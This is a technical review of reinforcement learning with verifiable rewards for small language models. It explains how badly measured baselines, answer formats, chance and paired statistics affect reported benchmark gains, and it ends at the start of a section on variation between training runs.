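# Separating real training signal from elicitation artifacts in small-model reinforcement learning

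## What reinforcement learning changes in a small model, and what else can raise its score

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model answers each question several times, the program rewards the right answers, and an update makes those answers more likely. Researchers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and code. On small models (roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters), it often raises benchmark scores by tens of points.

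An experiment by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made gains from reinforcement learning hard to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its accuracy on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points. When they replaced the correct rewards with random ones, accuracy still rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain came from something other than learning which answers were correct, and much of the 29.1-point gain may have too.

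### One training step

Reinforcement learning starts from either a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruction-tuned model, which has also been trained on requests and good replies. Software usually wraps each question in a chat template, a fixed text with special markers that show where the question ends and the answer should begin. The choice of template can affect a model's score more than anything else does. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems before any reinforcement learning. It scored 69.0% with no template, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work.

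The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took the usual method for training on human preferences and replaced its learned reward model with a function that checks answers. Most small-model studies now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

A GRPO step begins with sampling. The current model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers differ. Each complete answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. A program then finds the final answer in each rollout, compares it with the key, and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. From these rewards GRPO computes each rollout's advantage:

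$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, while $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of $G$ rollouts. Take eight rollouts, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (This is the population standard deviation, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also use. Code that divides by $G-1$ instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

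If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The training system *DAPO* (2025) discards these questions and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. With coin-toss rewards, all eight agree only 2 times in 256. A random-reward run therefore keeps updating the model on nearly every question, including those it always gets right, for which correct rewards would produce no update.

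Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone success in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65, while each success in an evenly split group gets +1. Liu and colleagues consider this a bias toward questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and they drop the division in their variant.

The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so when a rollout ends in a correct answer, the update also reinforces its layout and any muddled reasoning before the answer. A correctness reward is also partly a reward for format if the checker reads only what is inside an answer box, because a correct answer outside the box scores 0.

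Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update phase. With a 20% limit, raising a token's probability from 0.10 improves the training objective only up to 0.12. Many runs also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from a frozen reference copy. Liu and colleagues leave it out. They argue that its main purpose was to keep the model where a learned reward model stays accurate, and that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the model drifts. Researchers often plot accuracy alongside policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. Low entropy means confident, repetitive output.

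### The benchmarks

This literature relies mostly on a few mathematics tests. MATH-500 has 500 problems from the test set of the older MATH benchmark. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. AMC 2023 has 40 problems from two easier American competitions. One extra correct answer raises the score by 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500, 2.5 on AMC 2023 and 3.3 on a year of AIME.

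Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, with one attempt per question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. On short tests, many researchers average pass@1 over repeated attempts. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), for instance, uses 32 attempts per question on AIME and AMC and four on MATH-500. Averaging makes the score on those particular questions less noisy, but a year's AIME still has only 30 questions.

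The same benchmark name can refer to different sets of problems. In *EchoRL* (2026), "AMC" means 83 problems from 2022 and 2023. Readers can sometimes work out the set from the score. Liu and colleagues report 45.8% on "AMC" for one model with a single attempt per question. That is 38 out of 83, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that score.

### Training signal and elicitation

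Training signal is the information in the reward about which responses are better, which the update passes on to the model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that a random reward has none of it with respect to correctness. Write $R$ for the reward, $C$ for whether the response is correct, $X$ for the question and $H$ for the training so far. If chance alone sets $R$, then

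$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0,$$

meaning that someone who knows the question and the history learns nothing about correctness from seeing the reward. The proof has a condition that is easy to break in practice: no training decision may depend on the answer key, and that includes when to stop and which checkpoint (saved state of the model) to keep. A researcher who trains on coin tosses and then picks the checkpoint with the best test score has let the key back in.

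Elicitation means making a model use an ability it already has, by prompting or by training. Learning, by contrast, gives the model an ability it lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviours more likely from enlarging the set of behaviours the model can reach, and notes that reinforcement learning and training on worked examples can each do either.

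A model's starting score does not show whether an ability is latent or absent, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the two can look exactly alike until someone trains the model. Mao and colleagues report an example from OLMo, an openly documented model family. Two checkpoints each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but the same training with correct rewards raised one to 8.5% and the other to 55% in their best runs.

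Elicitation can also require training very few parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version.

Even when the reward's information causes a gain, the gain may not be a new ability. At a late pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B, Mao and colleagues found that correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3, so the information in the correct rewards clearly caused most of the gain. The comparison doesn't show whether training taught the model the arithmetic or elicited an ability it already had. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported a gain that looked like elicitation under an informative reward. Training raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer among K samples but left pass@K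 unchanged. The model could already produce the correct answers, and training made them more frequent.

Elicitation is still useful. A model that solves a problem on its first attempt is more useful than one that may need fifty attempts, and anyone assessing what other people could do with a model needs to know what a little training would bring out. An elicitation artifact is a gain wrongly credited to a method's reward or data when it comes from elicitation that could have been achieved without that method, such as learning the answer format.

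Suppose a new reward adds 20 points, and a reward for writing anything in an answer box adds 18 under otherwise identical training. The trained model is better at the test, but only 2 of the 20 points are evidence for the new reward. By the same subtraction, the figures from *Spurious Rewards* show that rewarding correct answers adds 7.7 points more than rewarding answers at random. Comparing the two runs also cancels out any error in measuring the starting score, because both start from the same model.

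### Seven explanations of a gain

| Explanation | How the score rises | Comparison that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Badly measured baseline | A poor template, a short token limit or unsuitable sampling settings held down the untrained model's score | The untrained model again, under its best prompt and settings |
| Chance | A lucky set of samples or a lucky training run | Repeated tests and repeated trainings, with the gain set against their spread |
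| Answer format | The trained model puts the same answers where the scoring program looks | Both models' stored outputs under one answer extractor; a training run with a format reward |
| An existing strategy used more often | The model shifts toward a method that already worked well for it | The strategy's frequency before and after; a prompt that asks the untrained model to use it |
| Regularization or sharpening by the optimizer | The update rule restrains the model or concentrates it on likely responses, whatever the reward | A random-reward control, with and without the suspected part of the algorithm |
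| Memorized test questions | Training brings out answers the model saw in pretraining | Newly written or freshly generated questions |
| New ability | The model solves problems that were beyond it | Pass@k of both models at large k, on clean questions |

Several of these can contribute to the same gain. Checking the baseline takes the least compute because it requires no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven popular papers and found that most reported starting scores well below the official ones. The coin-toss result also seems less strange once the baseline is considered. Shao and colleagues' model rose from 49.4% to about 70.8% with random rewards, while Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same untrained model by leaving out the prompt template. The two groups' test set-ups differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but changing the prompt raised the score nearly as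 much as random-reward training did.

Format is almost as easy to check. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored the outputs of four released pairs of 7B models, before and after RLVR, on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. With answer extractors copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. With a single extractor that also read answers stated in plain text, it was 4.0, so 82% of the original gain was format. But on free-form mathematics, where both models already boxed their answers, extractors that read the box showed almost no format gain. The same was true of a 32B pair trained with another recipe.

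When training makes a model use a strategy more often, arithmetic can show roughly how much of the gain comes from that shift. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes many of its solutions as Python code, which it cannot run. Shao and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without, and the share with code rose from 65% to over 90% in training. With 65% of answers using code, those accuracies give an overall score of 49.4%, which matches the untrained model's score. A 90% share would give 57.6%, and a 100% share 60.9%. If the two accuracies stay fixed, the shift toward code can account for 8 to 12 points of the 21.4-point gain, so something must also have improved within each kind of answer.

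The optimizer can favour some responses even when the reward does not. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a toy problem in which two options have the same average reward. A standard policy-gradient method behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start. If the more likely response also tends to be correct, this drift raises accuracy without any contribution from the reward.

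Memorization would make the same drift look like a larger improvement. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's earlier training data. Contamination cannot explain all of these results, because Mao and colleagues also saw large gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. Some large gains may also be due to chance. In one set of 16 random-reward runs that started at 13.5%, the best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. A paper that reported only the best run would overstate the typical gain.

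New ability is the hardest of the seven to establish. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a *Spurious Rewards* co-author treats much small-scale open RLVR as partly a matter of formatting and expects new behaviour to appear as laboratories use far more computing power for reinforcement learning. Denser rewards, which give credit for intermediate progress, may be another route. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares them with sparse rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, using a task about movie quotes, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using an AIME problem. Dense rewards sharply changed the course of learning, and the paper concludes that accurate, fine-grained feedback can take a model beyond what its base version finds by repeated sampling. One movie-quote task and one AIME problem are narrow evidence for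 that conclusion, but they are reason enough to test in each case whether reinforcement learning only elicits existing ability.

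## Measuring the untrained model fairly

A gain is the trained model's score minus the untrained model's, so each point that a bad test takes off the untrained model's score adds a point to the gain. The untrained model's score is also easier to get wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the checker can read, under one prompt and within one token limit, so the trained model soon adapts to these test conditions, while the untrained model has had no such training.

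Even a careful researcher can get a low baseline. Shao and colleagues got 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's official system prompt and the default set-up of a popular training framework. Other groups have published scores as high as 72.2% for the same model on the same 500 problems.

### Five ways to lose points

The chat template can lower the score the most. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 61.8% on MATH-500 when given the bare question, 50.4% after four worked examples, 33.0% in Qwen's own template and 21.2% in the R1 template. Templates also lower the scores of general-purpose base models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.6% without its official chat template and 40.0% with it. The instruction-tuned version scored 72.8% without the template and 72.2% with it, presumably because its developers had trained it on the template.

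Leaving out the template doesn't suit every model either. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, scored 1.6% on the bare questions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each model's output answered the question or just continued the text. Qwen2.5 models answered every bare question, while Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on questions and answers joined together. How sensible a prompt looks is also a poor guide to how well a model will score with it. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues put irrelevant placeholder text in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's prompt, and its score before training rose.

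A template fault is easy to see in the outputs because the model extends the question, makes up a second one, or drifts into unrelated text. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched a Qwen mathematics base model for features (patterns of internal activity with a recognizable meaning) that training suppresses. The strongly suppressed features respond to malformed characters, stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, leaked code and long runs of blank lines. If a sample of baseline outputs shows these problems, the score mostly measures the effect of the prompt.

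Leaving worked examples out of the prompt has a different effect: the model reasons soundly but gives its answer in no consistent format. Few-shot prompting puts several solved questions before the real one, so that the model can copy their layout. Du and colleagues found that it raised an untrained model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%. The trained model scored 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the untrained model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Few-shot prompting therefore matched nearly all of the training gain on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH-500.

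An answer parser, the code that finds the final answer in a response, can mark correct answers wrong if it accepts only one format. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the untrained model correctly works out that the answer is 7 but scores zero because it omits the answer tags. The trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tags. Du and colleagues graded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on both strict accuracy, which requires the right answer inside the tags used in training, and lenient accuracy, which falls back on the last number in the text. A short training run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%, while the share of outputs with valid tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%.

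Lenient grading does not hide a real improvement. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But a lenient parser can err in the other direction, because the last number in a response may belong to an extra question the model made up. A parser is too strict if it extracts no answer from many responses that have a clearly readable one in the last line.

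A short token limit cuts a response off before its answer. Such a response usually stops mid-sentence, and its length equals the limit exactly, so a script can count these cases. One developer measured a 1.7B model at 35% on GSM8K with a limit of 512 new tokens and at 42% with 1,024. Other responses hit the limit because base models often keep writing after they finish an answer. Raising the limit lets the model complete an unfinished solution, but responses that continue past the answer need a stopping rule.

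Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, and some models then repeat a sentence until they reach the token limit. At a high temperature, one unlikely word can lead an otherwise sound solution into error. The effect looks small on Qwen2.5 models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% with greedy decoding and averaged 68.5% over 16 samples at a temperature of 0.7, both without a template. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher with sampling, at 74.9% compared with 72.8% for greedy decoding. These scores differ by two to four points, while the template changed the scores of the two base models by 22 and 28 points.

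### The audit of seven papers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined how far such faults had affected seven papers that were popular on social media. They compared each paper's reported starting score with the published score for the same model, either in Qwen's official releases or in *Sober Reasoning*, a standardized re-evaluation. Where a paper described its test settings, they tried to guess what had gone wrong. Besides low starting scores, they found quite a few cases in which the trained model scored below the correctly measured score of the model it started from.

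The standardized baseline for *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, was 64.3%, 14.9 points above the reported one. In a note on the paper, researchers at the chip company Graphcore subtracted roughly 15 points from each reported gain. That left about 15 points for correct rewards, 10 for incorrect labels, 5 for random rewards and nothing for the format reward. They used an early release of the paper, in which the format reward added 16.4 points. In the June 2025 version it adds 13.8, which puts the model trained with that reward at 63.2%, about a point below the untrained model's standardized score.

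A blog summary of the audit, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the suspected fault in each of the other six papers. Two of these faults involve answer format. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* started from a model that did not follow the GSM8K answer format being used, and the untrained model outscored the trained one with the usual boxed format. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested its starting model without examples and in a poor format, and its trained model did not beat the official few-shot score. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reported starting scores well below those others obtain, and the suspected cause is either the temperature or the prompt.

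For the remaining three, Baobao Algorithm Notes blames low temperature. VeriFree, the paper on avoiding answer verifiers, used a temperature of 0 with Qwen3, against the advice in that model's documentation. The summary lists 0.1 as the unsuitable setting for both *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* and the paper on training with a single example. That explanation is doubtful for Qwen2.5 base models, since greedy decoding slightly helped them in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

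In the one-example paper, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. The starting score is close to the 33.0% that Liu and colleagues measured with Qwen's template and far below the 61.8% they measured without it. Starting from 61.8%, the gain would be 11.8 points instead of 37.6, so much of the reported gain may be format correction.

The table below shows how much the choice of baseline matters for the best-known of these results. It compares six published scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards and the 78.5% they reached with correct ones. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which tested many released models, reported one of the six scores.

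| Test of the untrained model on MATH-500 | Score | Gain left for random rewards | Gain left for correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, official system prompt | 49.4% | +21.4 | +29.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, four worked examples | 61.6% | +9.2 | +16.9 |
| *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* | 62.1% | +8.7 | +16.4 |
| Standardized score in the audit by Chandak and colleagues | 64.3% | +6.5 | +14.2 |
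| Liu and colleagues, no template | 69.0% | +1.8 | +9.5 |
| *Reasoning or Memorization?*, no template, greedy | 72.2% | −1.4 | +6.3 |

The last two rows differ by 3.2 points even though both groups gave the model bare questions and decoded greedily. Liu and colleagues capped responses at 3,000 tokens and the other group at 4,096, which may explain part of the difference.

Tables of standardized scores need checking too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* lists Qwen2.5-32B at 42.8% on MATH-500, below the 59.1% of Qwen2.5-7B. When a model scores far below a much smaller one from the same family, the test set-up is the first thing to check.

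### Would a better test lift the trained model too?

When the authors posted the audit on an online forum, a reader checked the 64.3% against the official report on Qwen2.5-Math. That report gave the base model 55.4% with four worked examples, so the reader found 49.4% quite believable. The authors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test, while their 64.3% was for MATH-500, on which two other papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had reported 64.8% and 63.6%. Liu and colleagues measured 61.6% with four examples, which also supports the authors' figure. The mix-up is easy to make because Qwen's release documents, including the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), give results on MATH.

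A second difficulty is that Qwen's official scores use worked examples, while many of the papers tested their trained models without any. Chandak and colleagues conceded that this comparison is not fully fair, but argued that a method that is said to improve reasoning should at least beat a baseline that requires no training. That argument holds for claims about reasoning. If a paper claims only that training makes a model usable without examples, the untrained model's score without examples is the right baseline.

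The reader's main objection was harder to answer. A better test set-up might add 15 points to every model, trained or not. Suppose it adds $b$ points to the untrained model and $t$ points to the trained one. Then

$$\text{fair gain} = \text{reported gain} - b + t.$$

Subtracting the whole baseline error, as Graphcore's researchers did, assumes that $t$ is zero. For random rewards, the fair gain is 21.4 − 14.9 + $t$, or 6.5 + $t$ points. If $t$ were as large as $b$, the gain would be the original 21.4 points. The authors agreed that someone should test all the models under one reliable set-up, but as far as they knew, the trained weights from the papers had not been released. The reader ended up thinking that the seven papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were wrong, and the authors called this a good takeaway.

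Other experiments suggest that $t$ is small when the problem is the format or the template. Worked examples raised the GSM8K score of Du and colleagues' untrained model by 35.2 points and lowered the trained model's score by 2.8. In Lyu's comparison of released models, most of the gain on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the same extractor parsed both models' outputs.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under three prompts. Before training, its average over five benchmarks was 7.9% in the R1 template, 24.2% in Qwen's template and 33.1% with no template. With suitable training questions, all three runs ended near 40%, so the gains were about 32, 16 and 7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the templates destroyed an ability that training then rebuilt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports the same pattern for the 7B model, where reinforcement learning mostly raised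 the score to what the untrained model already achieved without a template. Part of that score may come from memorized test questions, but the trained model has memorized them too, so the comparison remains fair.

Raising the token limit may help the trained model more than the untrained one if training has lengthened the responses. $t$ can also be negative, for instance when a tester removes the template from a model that learned to answer inside it. Measuring $t$ requires testing both models under the same conditions.

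### A fair comparison, step by step

Prompt selection starts with a development set of questions that resemble the test questions but do not overlap with them. The candidate prompts should include at least the bare question, the official template, the exact prompt from the training run, and a few-shot version. Each model gets the same candidate prompts, development questions, and options for temperature and token limit. Searching equally hard for each model matters because the best of twenty prompts will usually beat the best of two, if only by luck. Choosing the prompt on the test questions would inflate the score in the same way.

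After that, both models take the test under every prompt. Du and colleagues' few-shot experiment shows why a single row of results is not enough:

| Prompt | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, trained | Gain | MATH-500, untrained | MATH-500, trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 39.6% | 76.0% | +36.4 | 36.0% | 61.4% | +25.4 |
| Worked examples | 74.8% | 73.2% | −1.6 | 45.2% | 45.0% | −0.2 |
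| Better prompt for each model | 74.8% | 76.0% | +1.2 | 45.2% | 61.4% | +16.2 |

A researcher who used only one of these prompts could honestly report a gain of 25 points on MATH-500 or no gain at all. The bottom row is the best guide to what training added, because it allows each model its better prompt. It puts most of the GSM8K gain down to prompting and leaves a substantial gain on MATH-500. (In a new experiment, the development set should decide which prompt is better for which model.)

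The same parser should then label every stored response from both models as correct, wrong, unparsed or truncated. A response that gave a readable answer before it hit the token limit counts as correct or wrong. Truncated responses need their own count because they are fixed with a longer limit or a stop rule, while unparsed ones need a better parser or prompt.

Two accuracies follow from these counts. Overall accuracy divides the correct responses by all responses. Accuracy among parsed answers divides them by the correct and wrong ones only. The two are related by

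$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{share parsed} \times \text{accuracy among parsed answers}.$$

A model that scores 40% overall but 65% among parsed answers probably has a format problem, so accuracy among parsed answers is worth reporting. However, it is a poor measure of ability because the parsed answers are not a random sample. Truncation tends to remove the hard questions, which need the longest solutions, and this inflates the accuracy on the rest.

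The percentages and error ranges for Du and colleagues' strict and lenient scores correspond to a test of 120 questions. The untrained model put only 11 answers in the wrapper, and 6 of those (55%) were correct. The trained model wrapped 64 answers, and 21 (33%) were correct. Judged by accuracy among wrapped answers, training made the model much worse, but lenient accuracy, which covers all 120 questions, rose slightly. The untrained model may have used the wrapper mainly on questions it found easy, though 11 answers are too few to be sure.

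### When the parser loses 30% of the correct answers

Suppose an untrained model reaches the right answer on 300 of 500 questions, so its true accuracy is 60%. The parser misses 90 of those right answers (30%), so the measured baseline is 210 out of 500, or 42%. After training, the model reaches the right answer on 320 questions and the parser reads every response, so the score is 64% and the reported gain is 22 points. Training improved the model's true accuracy by 4 points. The other 18 points come from right answers that the untrained model gave but the parser missed.

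Accuracy among parsed answers will not reliably repair this. The result depends on how many of the untrained model's 200 wrong answers the parser also missed:

| Wrong answers that the parser missed | Parsed answers | Accuracy among parsed answers | Apparent gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 410 | 51.2% | +12.8 |
| 30% | 350 | 60.0% | +4.0 |
| 60% | 290 | 72.4% | −8.4 |

The method gives the true gain only in the middle row, where right and wrong answers were equally likely to go unread. In the bottom row, a model that improved by 4 points appears to have lost more than 8 points.

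The counts do set limits on the true accuracy. In the middle row, the parser could not read 150 responses. The untrained model's accuracy would be 42% if all of them were wrong and 72% if all were right. That range is too wide to judge a 4-point improvement, but reading the 150 responses by hand would give the exact figure. It would show that 90 were right, which raises the baseline from 210 correct answers to 300 and cuts the reported gain from 22 points to 4.

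## Separating a gain from random variation

The 4-point gain in the last example, from 300 correct answers out of 500 to 320, could still be luck. Another 500 questions might have suited the untrained model better. Either model might have sampled different responses to the same questions. A second training run with the same data and settings might have produced a weaker model.

### What each kind of repetition reduces

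Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how far the score would typically move with another draw. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, each answered once,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 30% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. For 70% on 500 questions, it is 2.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a model that scores 30% on one year's AIME, which has 30 questions, has an interval from about 14% to 46%.

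That error combines luck in the questions with luck in the responses. A tester can reduce the second kind by sampling $K$ responses to each question and averaging them:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_\text{questions} + V_\text{responses}/K}{n}$$

Here $V_\text{questions}$ is the variance in the model's true success rate from question to question, and $V_\text{responses}$ is the average variance of single responses to the same question. Miller gives an example where the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two variances are 1/12 and 1/6. On a 30-question test, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one response per question, 5.4 with 32 responses per question, and 5.3 with an unlimited number. Treating the 960 responses (32 for each of the 30 questions) as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points, less than a third of the correct 5.4.

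Greedy decoding removes random variation between responses to the same question, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for that purpose. In a true-or-false version of the same example, greedy decoding turns every question's success rate into 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions to 1/4, so the error is as large as with one sampled response per question, and averaging more responses per question can no longer reduce it.

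The formulas also assume that the questions are unrelated. Five numerical variants of one problem provide less information than five separate problems. When Miller accounted for this kind of grouping on a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

A claim about a training method has to allow for luck in the training run as well. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives the full formula for small agents in a grid world, with maps where a language-model test has questions. For $S$ training runs, it becomes

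$$\text{Var} = \frac{V_\text{run}}{S} + \frac{V_\text{question}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{run}\times\text{question}}}{Sn} + \frac{V_\text{response}}{SnK}.$$

The third term arises because some runs do better than others on particular questions. The second term drops out when two methods are tested on the same questions, unless the goal is to estimate how the gain would carry over to new ones.

| Repetition | Luck that it reduces | Luck that it leaves |
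|---|---|---|
| More responses per question | Sampled responses | Choice of questions; training run |
| More questions | Choice of questions; sampled responses | Training run |
| More training runs | Training run; sampled responses | Choice of questions |

### Comparing two models question by question

Questions that are hard for the untrained model are usually hard for the trained one too. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by subtracting the two scores on each question. A question counts +1 if only the trained model got it right, −1 if only the untrained model did, and 0 otherwise. If training gains $g$ questions and loses $l$,

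$$\text{SE}_\text{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g+l}{n} - \left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

The rise from 300 to 320 correct answers could have come about in several ways:

| Questions gained | Questions lost | Standard error of the 4-point gain | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1.5 points | 2.6 |
| 70 | 50 | 2.2 points | 1.8 |
| 110 | 90 | 2.8 points | 1.4 |
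| Unpaired calculation | | 3.1 points | 1.3 |

A gain is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Only the gain in the first row does, although every row has the same two total scores. Calculating the standard error therefore requires the result on each question, which a reader cannot recover from the totals.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models and gives a rule of thumb for tests with one response per question, which is that the paired standard error is about equal to the standard error of one model's score. In the example, this is about 2.2 points, as in the second row. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging several responses per question lowers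 it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging over several responses per question helps most when scores vary more with the sampling of responses than with the choice of questions. Wang found that on MATH-500, the question component of the paired standard error was typically less than half the response component.

### Twenty tests of the same model

The audit of seven papers took its standardized baselines from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). The paper also measures how much a score varies when only the evaluation seed changes, using nine models of 1.5B and 7B parameters tested 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

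The paper's text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but these are probably ranges between the lowest and highest scores. The figure caption describes variation of up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. Independent sampling on 30 questions cannot produce a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, the value when every answer is a coin toss. The paper's main results list standard deviations mostly between 2 and 9 points on AIME 2024. In 20 tests, the highest and lowest scores are usually about 3.7 standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 4 points would produce a range of about 15.

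Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 also shifted average accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, shifted it by up to 8. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 for a 7B one. Some of that difference could be chance. If single tests have a standard deviation of 6 points, averages of ten tests will still spread over about 4 points across five clusters by chance. Even so, both models in a comparison should run on the same hardware and software.

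Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested released models under the same set-up, using ten evaluation seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the larger tests. The first model in the table, R1-Distill-1.5B, is a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its large R1 model.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
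| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting model | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the re-evaluation, Open-RS2 gained 2.6 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of 2.9 from the repeated tests. Of the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. Its 8.3-point gain on AIME 2024 has a standard error of 2.6, so luck in the responses is an unlikely explanation. (Both standard errors apply to those 30 questions only.)

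Reinforcement learning did better on base models. Oat-Zero-7B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 but almost nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Most models trained this way still did not clearly beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions; the exception was Open Reasoner Zero 7B.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions gave larger gains that also held on AIME 2025, but those solutions came from much larger models. The fine-tuned models therefore had a stronger teacher as well as a different training method. Each released model also comes from a single training run, so repeated tests can show that DeepScaleR is better than its starting model, but not that the same recipe would work again.

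### Variation between training runs

A training seed usually controls the order of the questions and the sampling of rollouts. It may also control which questions the run uses, as in *WinDOM* (2026), where the seed selects 8,000 prompts from a larger set. The starting model is the same for every seed.

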